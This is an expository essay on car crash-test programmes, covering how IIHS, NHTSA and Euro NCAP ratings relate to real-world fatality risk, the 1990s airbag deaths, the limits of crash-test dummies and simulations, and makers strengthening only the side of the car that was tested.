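Six years between major changes is fairly typical. Kia introduced the Telluride as a 2020 model and redesigned it for 2027. Smaller changes come at any time. IIHS gives the new Telluride its award only if Kia built the car after June 2026, because earlier ones had worse headlights. IIHS's *Safe vehicles for teens* explains that some of its recommendations depend on build dates because carmakers improve safety partway through a model year.

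### What has hardly changed since 1959

A redesign usually doesn't change the basic way a car protects people. The front crumples, which gives the cabin more distance to stop. The cabin stays rigid, which helps keep the people inside from being crushed. Seat belts slow them down with the cabin, and airbags spread the load on the head and chest.

Béla Barényi, an engineer at Daimler-Benz, patented the combination of soft ends and a rigid cabin in the early 1950s, and Mercedes-Benz put it into production in 1959. Volvo introduced the three-point belt the same year. Airbags reached the market in the 1970s and became common in the 1990s. Makers have since added curtain airbags, stronger steels and belts that adjust their own tension, all within the same scheme. Euro NCAP (2025) still groups structure, seatbelts, airbags and head restraints as "traditional" crash protection.

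The layout of the modern jetliner dates from the same decade. By this measure, cars are much closer to Downer's idea of design stability than their yearly changes suggest.

### Is the counterexample real?

Carry-over ratings save money, but crash testing would work without them. If every maker redesigned every model each year, NHTSA would have to test about 400 models instead of 37. That would be nearly eleven times the work, but each test would still be as informative as it is now. Aviation regulators can't get the evidence they need just by spending more, because no budget can buy a billion hours of service for a new aircraft.

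A new car doesn't always have a rating on its first day. NHTSA requires the stars only on cars built at least 30 days after it notifies the maker of the result, so the earliest buyers may find none. When a maker sponsors its own car's assessment, Euro NCAP wants the result published within six months of the first deliveries. These delays come from scheduling and paperwork, not from waiting for road experience.

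Crash tests may miss important dangers when a car's design changes substantially. Engineers chose the dummies, sensors and barriers after decades of seeing how conventional cars injure people. A new car with a conventional design will probably injure people in the same ways, so the tests measure most of what matters. If the design were unconventional, the readings would be just as precise but might miss the car's worst danger.

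Electric cars from new makers are the best available check on this. They have a heavy battery under the floor and no engine in front, and some come from companies with little history of building cars. Testers have had no trouble rating them. Euro NCAP reports that Togg, a Turkish electric brand, had outstanding results when it first appeared in 2025, and that a group of new Chinese brands received excellent scores with few exceptions. In the United States, WTKR's *IIHS announces 2026 top safety awards with stricter crash requirements* lists the Rivian R1S and the Tesla Cybertruck among the winners, both from companies founded this century.

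This is good evidence that a maker doesn't need a long record for its car to do well in a crash test, but weaker evidence about new designs. Several of the Chinese brands are new only to Euro NCAP. Hongqi dates from the 1950s, and Geely has owned Volvo Cars since 2010. More importantly, all these cars still protect people with crumpling ends, a rigid cabin, belts and airbags. A battery changes the car's weight and the path of the crash forces, which a barrier test measures well.

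Testers had to add to the tests where electric cars brought new dangers. Readings from a dummy's head or chest can't show whether rescuers will be able to open the doors, or whether the battery will catch fire an hour later. Since 2026, when electric cars had been on sale in Europe for more than a decade, Euro NCAP has required electrically powered outside door handles to work after a crash. It also expects electric cars to warn of a battery fire.

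Cars therefore show that a product can be tested usefully even while its design changes. But testers may still need some stability in the ways the product can hurt people. A maker can change the steel, the shape and the source of power, and a barrier test will still catch most of what goes wrong. If the maker turned the front seats to face backwards, engineers would first have to work out which injuries to look for and whether a dummy designed for forward-facing seats could detect them.

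## Do cars that score well protect people better on the road?

A crash test measures what happens to a dummy, and its score is useful only if it predicts what happens to people. Researchers can check this against accident records, which usually list the car and who died. They have used the records to test two claims. The first is that cars with better ratings are safer, and the second is that testing has made cars safer. Either could be true without the other. Scores could rank cars perfectly even if no maker ever changed a design because of them. And if a test pushed every maker to the same high standard, it would save lives, but its scores wouldn't help buyers choose between cars.

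### Separating the car from its driver

The number of deaths in each model divided by the number of those cars on the road is a poor way to check a ranking, because it mostly reflects who drives them. Kahane's 1994 report for NHTSA, *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, explained that powerful cars that appeal to young men have exceptionally many fatal crashes, even when they are as crashworthy as other cars.

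Kahane avoided much of the problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers go through essentially the same crash, so it hardly matters which of them was driving badly beforehand. The cars' weights and the drivers' frailty still matter a great deal, so Kahane fitted formulas that predict each driver's risk from the car's weight and the driver's age and sex. For example, when belted 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars collide with belted 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, the formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women. Without a correction, differences that large would hide any effect of the test scores.

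NHTSA's staff found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts and the agency had crash-tested both models. They accepted a later model year only if the car was basically unchanged since its test, so the study relied on the same kind of judgment as a carry-over rating. In 125 of the collisions, one car's dummy had recorded more than 56 g in the chest and the other's had recorded 56 g or less. Eighty drivers died in the cars with the higher readings, where the formulas had predicted 68.2 deaths, and 74 died in the cars with the lower readings, where the formulas had predicted 77.6. Relative to those predictions, the risk of death was 19% lower in the cars with the lower readings ((74 ÷ 77.6) ÷ (80 ÷ 68.2) = 0.81).

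Kahane combined the head, chest and thigh readings and found that drivers of cars with good scores had a 20 to 25% lower risk of death than drivers of equally heavy cars with poor scores. This may slightly overstate the difference, because he chose the 56 g dividing line to give the largest gap in a sample of about that size, and he fitted his best composite score to the same crashes. Other reasonable dividing lines also gave significant results, though. Thigh readings alone showed a 20% difference in risk, which is puzzling because leg injuries seldom kill. Kahane noted that well-designed cars tend to score well on everything, so a good thigh reading may predict fewer deaths partly because it is a sign of good engineering elsewhere in the car.

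Harless and Hoffer (2007), in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, used another way to control for differences between drivers. They compared versions of the same model line that testers had crashed more than once, reasoning that successive versions attract similar drivers. Among passenger cars, they found large differences in the risk of death between versions with five NHTSA stars and versions with fewer. IIHS's frontal ratings also predicted deaths in cars but not in trucks, although far fewer model lines had repeated IIHS tests than repeated NHTSA ones. A redesigned car may improve in many ways at once, so this method can attribute to the rating a drop in deaths that other improvements caused.

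Harless and Hoffer described the earlier research as mixed. Studies of crashes that closely resembled the laboratory test generally found that scores predicted risk, but studies of other crashes found little or no support for this.

### How much difference a good rating makes

IIHS has published several studies of its own ratings. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) examined the original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h). In head-on crashes between good-rated and poor-rated vehicles, the driver of the good-rated vehicle had 74% lower odds of dying. The sample was small, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 91%. Across all two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles, the odds were 34% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.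 Death rates per registered vehicle did not always follow the order of the ratings, since the rates for acceptable and marginal vehicles sometimes fell outside the range between good and poor.

The 74% is also a reduction in odds, which is much larger than the reduction in risk when deaths are common. Driver deaths are common in the crashes Farmer studied, because each had killed somebody. If 70% of the drivers of vehicles rated poor died, 74% lower odds would mean that 38% of the drivers of those rated good died, a 46% lower risk. IIHS (2025) also gives 46% for head-on crashes in a summary of its tests, possibly because of a similar conversion.

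The strongest result comes from side crashes. *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 70% less likely to die in a left-side impact than drivers of poor-rated ones. The study compared the share of drivers in such impacts who were killed from 2000 to 2009, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. It included only vehicles with standard side airbags for the head and torso, because no vehicle without head-protecting side airbags had ever earned a good rating and the result might otherwise have shown only that airbags work. The rating for the vehicle's structure predicted deaths far better than the dummy's injury readings, according to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011).

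Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, used much the same method for the test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. The gap between good and poor was just 12%. The table restates both sets of results as the number of drivers who would die in crashes that would kill 100 drivers of poor-rated vehicles:

| Rating | Left-side crashes | Frontal crashes, by small-overlap rating |
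|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 100 |
| Marginal | 51 | 95 (not statistically significant) |
| Acceptable | 36 | 89 |
| Good | 30 | 88 |

In both columns, avoiding a poor rating matters much more than getting a good one instead of an acceptable one.

The frontal figures are smaller partly because American crash databases don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of vehicles with good ratings in the older test. If the new rating mattered only in that quarter, a 12% reduction overall would require a reduction of nearly half within it, though nobody has measured the effect on small-overlap crashes directly. The comparison was also harder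 because nearly all the vehicles with poor small-overlap ratings had already done well in the older frontal test.

Some confounding remains in all these studies. Age and sex are rough stand-ins for how people drive, and the studies by Teoh and his colleagues do not adjust for the speed of each crash. Dividing deaths by reported crashes can also mislead, because a model will look safer if its owners report more minor scrapes. Teoh and Lund got similar results for deaths per registered vehicle, so differences in reporting probably don't explain the gap in side crashes. But vehicles with better side ratings also tended to have lower death rates in other kinds of crash. Teoh and Lund attribute this to strong cabins, which is plausible, but we would see the same pattern if more careful people bought the better-rated vehicles.

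### European stars and passengers in the back

European studies also find that cars with higher ratings protect people better. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) compared cars that had hit each other and found that those with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating. The difference appeared only for severe and fatal injuries, and they warned that the correlation might be weaker for individual models.

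A larger Swedish study, *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, 2019), used about 202,000 two-car crashes reported by police and 58,000 injuries reported by emergency care centres. Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 40% (±16 points) lower risk of fatal injury, a 42% lower risk of injuries that left permanent impairment, and a 22% lower risk of serious and fatal injuries combined. Kullgren and colleagues warned that researchers need to keep checking ratings that reward a car's overall safety, as Euro NCAP's stars do.

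The evidence is weaker for people in the back seat, even though the IIHS side test includes a dummy there. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no association between side ratings and deaths among adults sitting on the side that was hit. Of the passengers in good-rated vehicles, 58% died, compared with 55% in poor-rated ones. But only 172 passengers were in rated vehicles, and the study covered only fatal crashes, so it left out any crash in which a good car saved everyone inside and nobody in the other vehicle died. *Side impact motor vehicle crashes* included less serious crashes and also found no orderly pattern. About 2% of rear passengers suffered serious or fatal injuries in both good-rated and poor-rated vehicles, compared with 8% in acceptable ones. With 411 passengers in rated vehicles, these percentages can easily vary by chance, so they neither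 confirm nor refute the rating.

### When nearly every car gets the top mark

When IIHS started its small-overlap test in 2012, about 10% of the vehicles it tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2023, nearly every vehicle earned a good rating. In the side test, the share rated good rose from about a third in the first two years to 78% by early 2011 and later to nearly all. Scores have also been high in Europe, where 41 of the 55 cars in Euro NCAP's *The year in numbers 2019* (2020) had five stars and none had fewer than three.

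Ratings become less useful for comparing cars as more cars earn the top grade, even if the test is as good as ever. If cars were split evenly among four grades, two picked at random would have different grades 75% of the time. If 95% earned the top grade and the rest earned the one below, two picked at random would have different grades less than 10% of the time. Cars with the same grade may still differ in how well they protect people, but buyers can't learn this from the grade. Researchers also run out of badly rated new cars to compare with the good ones.

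In *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*, Fu and Lee (2022) compared NHTSA's star ratings with injuries to 14,762 drivers in two-vehicle crashes in Maryland from 2015 to 2020. Over 90% of the cars had four or five stars. Men in four-star cars had 44% lower odds of severe injury than men in cars with three stars or fewer, but men in five-star cars had only 34% lower odds. For women, an overall rating of four or five stars made no clear difference on average, although five stars in the side test were associated with lower odds of severe injury for both sexes.

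Four-star cars probably aren't safer than five-star ones. Fu and Lee's models leave out the car's weight and whether the driver wore a seat belt, and differences in either could easily produce a gap of that size. Still, the result suggests that buyers can learn little from NHTSA's top two grades about which car will protect them better.

Testers can restore the differences between cars' scores by making a test harder. IIHS's current side test uses a heavier barrier at a higher speed, which gives the crash 82% more energy. But researchers then have to wait for enough real crashes to validate the new test. The study of the original side test appeared eight years after the test began, and the study of the small-overlap test appeared after eleven. IIHS could then show that the small-overlap rating had distinguished safer cars from more dangerous ones, but by that time almost every new vehicle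 had a good rating, so buyers could no longer use it to choose between new cars.

### Did testing make the cars safer?

The largest estimate of lives saved comes from NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, which estimates that federal safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019. That includes 40,348 deaths in 2019 alone, about half of them prevented by seat belts. Around 36,000 people died on American roads that year, so the estimate implies that more than twice as many would have died without the standards.

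These numbers depend on a comparison with a hypothetical fleet that has none of the safety technologies. A notice in the Federal Register (2015) explains the method behind an earlier estimate. NHTSA starts with the people who actually died and works out how many would have died in that fleet. For example, according to IIHS (2025), a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front occupant's risk of death in a car by 45%. So for every 55 belted front occupants who died, 100 would have died without belts, which means the belts saved 45 lives. NHTSA makes this kind of calculation for each technology, using its own estimates of how well each one works.

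The calculation shows what the equipment achieved, but not what makers would have done without the law. The method in the 2015 notice even counts equipment that makers installed before any standard required it. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates what makers did voluntarily from what they did because of NHTSA's requirements, and attributes 63% of the net monetary benefits to the requirements.

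Even that share doesn't measure what crash testing achieved, because a rule requiring belts in every car would save lives without any crash test. NHTSA doesn't estimate how many lives testing programmes saved, except for the first few years of its own ratings, because cars were improving at the same time in ways it had already counted.

There is better evidence that tests change designs. The small-overlap test originally covered only the driver's side, and IIHS found that makers didn't always strengthen the passenger's side, whereas general progress in engineering would have improved both. IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017, and nearly all vehicles now do well in that test too.

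Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, have tried to put a number on the effect. In this preprint, they estimate that improvements made in response to IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. Their imaginary fleet is one in which the share of rated vehicles with good ratings never rose above its starting level. For each year and test, they calculate

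lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

where D is the number of deaths that year in the relevant kind of crash, E is the reduction in the death rate that goes with a good rating, G is the share of vehicles rated good that year, and G₀ is the share at the start. If a good rating cuts the death rate by 47%, and the share of good vehicles has risen from 20% to 90%, then a year with 1,000 deaths would have had about 1,570 without the improvement.

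Schumacher and colleagues tried to avoid crediting the tests with the benefits of other advances. In their main estimate, they counted only vehicles with frontal airbags and, from model year 2008, only those that also had side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids. They also analysed belted and unbelted people separately, because people in lower-rated vehicles wore belts less often. Separating the two groups lowered the total from 52,937.

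Their values for E are otherwise mostly unadjusted for the driver's age and sex or the vehicle's weight. More than half of the people saved weren't wearing belts, although the dummies in IIHS crash tests do wear them. In the original frontal test, a good rating was associated with a death rate that was 44% lower for unbelted people but only 19% lower for belted people. A stronger cabin may help unbelted people more, but the gap could also come from differences between the people who drive newer and older cars.

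The total also assumes that carmakers would have made none of these improvements in 25 years without the tests. That is hard to believe, because they were also responding to new laws and to one another. If half of each year's rise in good ratings would have happened anyway, the formula gives about 24,000 lives saved by the tests instead of 48,000.

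## Why can a few test crashes stand for so many real ones?

A laboratory tests a car model by crashing it a handful of times in a few set ways. On the road, the same model is in thousands of crashes, into trees, lorries and other cars, at all speeds and angles and with all sorts of people on board. Accident records show that buyers can learn something about these real crashes from the tests, though it isn't obvious why.

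A few test crashes can stand for many real ones partly because engineers understand the mechanics of a collision and researchers have measured roughly what the human body withstands. Most serious crashes also belong to a few types, which investigators can identify from accident records, and a car behaves in a laboratory much as it does on the road. One crash harms only the people in or near it, so some testing mistakes are tolerable. These reasons have limits, and American regulators encountered one in the 1990s, when airbags began killing people in slow crashes.

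### From one speed to another

A moving car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A car travelling at 56 km/h (35 mph) is a sixth faster than the same car at 48 km/h (30 mph), but it has about 36% more energy, because (56 ÷ 48)² is 1.36. When the car hits a rigid barrier, its front end has to absorb nearly all of that energy.

If a car's front end resists with a steady force as it crumples, the length that crumples is proportional to the energy of the crash. A front that crumples by 55 cm at 48 km/h would then need about 75 cm at 56 km/h. If the car has only 65 cm to spare, the cabin keeps its shape in the slower crash but starts to collapse in the faster one. Real structures don't resist so steadily, but a slower crash of the same kind still leaves them with less energy to absorb. An engineer who has seen a cabin survive at 56 km/h can therefore be confident about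 48 or 30 km/h without crashing another car, but less confident about 64 km/h, where the energy is 31% higher than at 56 km/h.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a test result supports a prediction about an untested case only if somebody has a theory of what causes the result. For example, they expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers know how speed, acceleration and the car's construction affect what happens. They contrast this with AI models, for which they say no such theory exists, and support the contrast with an experiment on reworded requests to language models.

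The general argument seems right. Repeated crashes at 56 km/h can't show how a car performs at 40 km/h unless testers also know how damage depends on speed. But the claim about lower speeds is too broad, even for cars.

### Airbags that killed in slow crashes

In 1983 only 14% of American drivers wore seat belts. The next year the government amended Standard 208, the federal rule on occupant protection, to require cars to protect occupants without any action on their part. From 1987, carmakers had to fit airbags or automatic belts to a growing share of new cars. The test for an airbag was a crash into a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph, with unbelted dummies the size of a mid-sized man.

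An airbag has very little time to catch an unbelted man. If the car stops from 30 mph at a steady rate in a tenth of a second, he moves 30 cm closer to the steering wheel in the first 67 milliseconds. The sensor has to detect the crash and the bag has to fill within that time, with enough pressure to stop a body of nearly 80 kg. To do this, the bag has to burst out of its cover violently.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) explains how an airbag could kill. The bag pushes hardest as it begins to inflate. Someone very close to it can be hit by the cover as it breaks open, or by the bag as it wraps around their head and then snaps into its full shape. In September 1995, a five-month-old girl in California died in a Toyota Camry whose speed changed by less than 10 mph in the crash. She was properly strapped into a rear-facing child seat, which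 put her head next to the passenger airbag.

NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 confirmed deaths of this kind up to the start of 2009: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. The yearly number rose from one in 1990 to 52 in 1997, then fell back to one in 2008. NHTSA counted only deaths in minor and moderate crashes. Kindelberger's conference paper on the investigations defines these as crashes that changed the car's speed by no more than 24 mph (39 km/h).

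NHTSA concluded that the one fact common to everyone killed by an air bag was that they were very close to it when it fired. At first the victims had seemed to have their size in common. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Bags Put Women At Risk, Data Show* reported that 15 of the first 18 drivers killed were women between 4 feet 8 inches and 5 feet 5 inches tall (142 to 165 cm). Short drivers sit close to the wheel, and many of the children killed weren't wearing belts and slid forward when the driver braked. NHTSA also stated that the vehicle's speed was not a cause.

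Airbags had saved an estimated 28,244 lives by the start of 2009, far more than they had taken. The record of passenger airbags was much worse in the early years. In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that they had saved 164 people, and its investigators had identified 31 crashes in which one of these airbags had killed a child.

### How NHTSA changed the tests

In March 1997, NHTSA let carmakers replace the unbelted barrier crash with an easier sled test so that they could quickly fit less forceful airbags. The sled test used the same standard jolt for every model, and technicians fired the airbag themselves. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* reports that peak pressure in the redesigned airbags fell by 13 to 16%. Over comparable periods, the rate of deaths caused by airbags was 66% lower in 1998 models than in 1996 and 1997 models.

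Part of that fall came from parents moving children to the back seat. From 1995 to 2001, the share of children aged up to three who rode in the front fell from 26% to 8%, and airbag deaths in that age group fell by about two-thirds. Among children aged eight to twelve, the share in front fell only from 39% to 35%, and deaths fell only a little. If gentler airbags explained the whole fall, deaths among the older children would presumably have fallen more. Fatal-crash records up to 2004 showed no significant change in the overall risk for drivers and adult passengers, so adults seem to have lost little protection when makers reduced the airbags' force.

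The sled test had a serious drawback in that the result no longer depended on the car's own front end or crash sensor, because every model received the same jolt and a technician fired the airbag. In May 2000 NHTSA therefore brought back the barrier crash for unbelted dummies, and had to choose between a top speed of 25 mph and the old 30 mph, which carries 44% more energy.

Carmakers argued for running the unbelted test at 25 mph. They said that at 30 mph an unbelted man needs a deep airbag, which can hit a small woman near the wheel while it is still unfolding. NHTSA's *High Speed Unbelted Test Requirement of FMVSS No. 208* (2000) gives some reason to doubt that this conflict was unavoidable. Of 14 production vehicles from 1998 and 1999, 12 still met every limit for a mid-sized male driver at 30 mph. NHTSA also crashed seven of these models with small female dummies, and three met every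 limit in both front seats. One small car, the Saturn SL1, passed with both sizes of dummy and also passed a test of whether the driver's airbag could fire safely with somebody very close to it.

By the late 1990s, some makers could pass the old test without a dangerous airbag, though they relied on improvements that early airbags often lacked, such as recessed bags and better folding patterns. The old test's main fault was that no dummy sat close to the airbag and none was the size of a child, so a violent airbag scored as well as a gentle one.

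NHTSA chose 25 mph anyway, because it was unsure that makers could protect everyone at 30 mph and wanted to put the people most at risk first. The new rule also added dummies representing infants, children and small women. A maker could either design the bag to switch off when a child was in the seat or show that it inflated gently enough to be safe. Makers phased in the new bags from the 2003 model year. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had not confirmed any child deaths caused by airbags in vehicles from model year 2004 or later.

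### What is left of the claim about lower speeds

Most of the people who died in these slow crashes would probably have lived if the airbag had not fired. The prediction from higher speeds was therefore right about the car's structure but wrong about the airbag, which adds energy of its own. An early airbag did nothing below its trigger speed, but just above it inflated with full force, even though the occupant had little to gain. So a crash at 15 mph could be more dangerous than one at 5 mph almost entirely because the airbag fired.

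NHTSA saw something similar with dummies in the 1999 Toyota Tacoma pickup. Film of the tests suggested that the passenger airbag held the dummy's head back while its chest kept moving forward. At 25 mph, the neck injury score was 1.01 for the mid-sized male dummy and 1.82 for the small female dummy, against a limit of 1.0. The pickup also had trouble meeting the neck limit at 30 mph, so testing at the lower speed didn't eliminate the problem.

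Engineers should be similarly careful with other devices that have to be triggered, such as a belt that tightens itself or a bonnet that springs up to cushion a pedestrian's head. They can still predict what such a device will do, but they need to know when it fires, how hard, and who might be in the way.

Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulated products sometimes cause harm, but argue that the harm leads people to correct the causal theory and then the rules. This describes the airbag case quite well. Investigators discovered that distance mattered, and NHTSA wrote tests that put a dummy close to the bag. The theory made a quick correction possible, but it hadn't shown the regulator beforehand that something was missing.

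### Choosing which crashes to stage

The energy argument works for crashes that differ in speed and little else. It doesn't help an engineer use a full-width crash to predict what happens when only a corner of the car hits a tree. The tree may miss the two main beams in the front of the car, which absorb most of the energy in a full-width crash. To decide which kinds of crash to stage, testers need records of how people get hurt in real ones.

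IIHS used records of real crashes to choose the overlap for its small-overlap test. The records showed how often small-overlap crashes killed or seriously injured drivers of vehicles that had done well in the older frontal test. IIHS kept the older test's speed.

Crash records can also lead testers to choose a lower speed. In 2026 Euro NCAP replaced its 50 km/h full-width crash, which the law now requires anyway, with one at 35 km/h, which carries about half as much energy. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* cites crash studies which found that a significant proportion of injuries happen in fairly mild crashes and that older people are particularly at risk in them. The slower test is useful because success at 50 km/h could only guarantee success at 35 km/h for the same person. A belt that suits a healthy 40-year-old at 50 km/h may break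 the ribs of an 80-year-old at 35 km/h. Euro NCAP hopes the slower test will encourage makers to fit belts and airbags that adjust to the person and the crash.

Testers also have to revise the staged crashes as traffic changes. The cars that Euro NCAP tested from 2012 to 2018 weighed 1,453 kg on average, and those tested from 2019 to 2025 weighed 1,803 kg. Euro NCAP plans to use a 1,550 kg trolley in its moving-barrier test from 2029. The trolley is lighter than a typical new car because the average car on EU roads is about 12 years old, and older cars tend to be lighter.

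A few types of crash cause many injuries, though not all. Side impacts, for example, account for 28 to 38% of serious injuries and deaths in the data Euro NCAP uses. An unusual crash, such as a car sliding backwards under a lorry, may not resemble any test, and then a good rating is only weak evidence that the people inside will survive.

### Whose body does a dummy stand for?

Even when a test uses the right kind of crash, the dummy's readings have to be translated into injuries to a person. Researchers work out how readings relate to injuries from experiments on cadavers and volunteers and from reconstructed accidents. The relationship depends on the person's size, sex and age, but there are only a few types of dummy.

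The mid-sized male dummy represents a 50th-percentile man, so about half of men are bigger. The usual female dummy represents a 5th-percentile woman, who is smaller than about 95% of women, and the large male dummy represents a 95th-percentile man. Nobody has a frontal-crash dummy of an average woman. Testers can plausibly infer that a car that protects a small woman and a mid-sized man will also protect people in between, but this assumes that average-sized women are injured in the same way as smaller women or as men.

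The Euro NCAP paper cites accident research in which small women had a higher risk of leg injuries, and it says real-world data show that women lack protection in crashes from behind. Meanwhile, car seats had been improving steadily in tests that used only a mid-sized male dummy. Older people have about twice the injury risk of younger ones. These differences in injury risk may partly reflect the cars each group drives and the crashes they have, rather than their bodies or the choice of dummy.

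Chest limits depend heavily on the age of the person they are meant to protect. If the small female dummy's breastbone moves 34 mm towards the spine, the estimated chance of a serious chest injury for a 65-year-old is 50%. Euro NCAP gives no points for the chest at that reading in its 35 and 50 km/h crashes. At 56 km/h it allows up to 42 mm, based on the risk for a 45-year-old. NHTSA's limit for the same dummy in 2000 was 52 mm, so a car could meet it comfortably and still leave an older woman more likely than not to suffer a serious chest injury.

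Some of these limits are also based on little evidence. Euro NCAP set the chest reading that earns full points for the small female dummy by scaling down the male dummy's. Children's rib cages are so flexible that their ribs seldom break, so a limit scaled down from adults may represent the wrong injury. Dummy readings can also be sensitive to small changes in position. In side impacts, moving one dummy's arm slightly can increase the movement of its top rib from 20 to 40 mm, which raises the estimated risk of injury from zero to 50%.

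Better female dummies are in development. NHTSA has published drawings, a qualification manual and repeatability results for a small female version of the THOR dummy. This one, too, represents a 5th-percentile woman. Euro NCAP has used it in several crash tests and will decide whether to adopt it for 2029. Euro NCAP is also evaluating EvaRID, a dummy of an average-sized woman for crashes from behind. Its first physical prototypes appeared in 2025.

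### Filling the gaps with sleds and simulations

Three speeds, three sizes of adult and two front seats make 18 combinations. Euro NCAP's two full frontal crashes cover four of them. The sled tests and simulations that it added in 2026 bring the total to 12:

| Type of test | Speed | Driver | Front passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crash, whole width of the car | 35 km/h | Small woman | Mid-sized man |
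| Full crash, into a moving trolley | 50 km/h | Mid-sized man | Small woman |
| Sled | 50 km/h | Mid-sized man | Large man |
| Sled | 56 km/h | Large man | Small woman |
| Simulation | 35 km/h | Mid-sized man | Small woman |
| Simulation | 50 km/h | Small woman | Large man |
| Simulation | 56 km/h | Small woman | Mid-sized man |

A simulation is a prediction from theory, so Euro NCAP checks the theory against real sled tests. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) requires the maker to simulate the two sled tests and the three extra cases, and to submit all the results at least two weeks before the sled tests. The maker can't change its computer model of the car afterwards. If the predictions don't match the sled results, Euro NCAP may let the maker repeat the sled simulations, correcting only inputs such as the dummy's exact position and the measured jolt.

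The comparison is fairly loose. For each important injury reading, the prediction may differ from the sled result by up to 30% of the limit. The chest limit for the mid-sized male Hybrid III dummy is 42 mm, and a reading of 20 mm earns full points. If the sled test gives 30 mm, any prediction between about 17 and 43 mm is close enough, a range that runs from full points to none. The simulated curves must also be similar in shape to the measured ones. This rules out some bad models, but a maker could still pass with a model that is noticeably too optimistic.

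Euro NCAP has also begun collecting simulations with human body models, which represent a person's tissues instead of a dummy's steel and rubber. Makers must first show that the model reproduces a wide range of cadaver experiments. The simulations don't affect a car's score yet, but from 2029 Euro NCAP plans to score them and to include a model of an average-sized woman, for whom it has no dummy for frontal crash tests.

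### Two conditions that cars meet almost for free

All of this assumes that a car does the same thing in a test as it would in a similar crash on the road. This is almost certainly true of the structure, since a steel beam folds the same way in both. The computer that fires the airbags works mainly from measurements of the crash, which are also much the same in both. Seat sensors that distinguish people from dummies are an exception, and testers bypass them. Car designers know about the tests, and some have designed for them too narrowly, but the finished car doesn't behave differently because it is in a laboratory.

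Testers also benefit because crashes are separate events. A crash may kill everyone in two cars, but it doesn't make the next crash any worse. This limits the harm when a test is wrong, though it doesn't make the test more accurate, because the harm builds up one crash at a time and investigators can notice it before most of it has happened. NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an airbag in 1991, and airbags had killed eight people by the end of 1992. Even so, yearly airbag deaths rose for another four years before the agency changed the test.

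## What have crash tests missed, and how did it come to light?

A car can do well in a crash test and still protect people badly on the road. Its maker may have strengthened only the parts stressed in the test, or may have cheated. Some dangers also appear only after years of use, or in conditions that laboratories don't recreate. All of these problems have occurred in real cars, and crash laboratories discovered only some of them.

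### Strong on the left, weak on the right

The small-overlap test that IIHS introduced in 2012 hit only the driver's side, because cars on the road always have a driver but often no passenger. By June 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

IIHS engineers crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings at the same 40 mph (64 km/h), but with the barrier on the passenger's side. They also removed the bumper covers to see whether the structure looked the same on both sides.

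| Model | Rating it would earn on the passenger's side | Structure looks the same on both sides? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No |

In the RAV4, the maximum intrusion into the cabin was 13 inches (33 cm) more than on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Rogue it was 10 inches (25 cm) more, and the door-hinge pillar tore off completely. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, identified intrusion as the main reason for the lower ratings. Some passenger dummies also recorded higher forces than driver dummies in the leg nearer the door.

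The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their passenger's sides were also pushed in much farther than their driver's sides. IIHS thinks the makers probably used a stronger material, or a few extra millimetres of metal, only on the driver's side. That difference wouldn't be visible, so the engineers needed a crash test to find it.

Some of the differences have innocent explanations. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side of any car. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but the car lost a grade because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags.

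But a spot check suggests that makers had designed for the test. IIHS also ran its older frontal test, with 40% overlap, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both would have earned good ratings, even though the RAV4 had done very badly in the small-overlap crash. Becky Mueller of IIHS pointed out that makers sell many of these models worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run the older test on the right side of the car. Makers therefore had a reason to strengthen both sides for that test, whereas only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it did so only on the left side.

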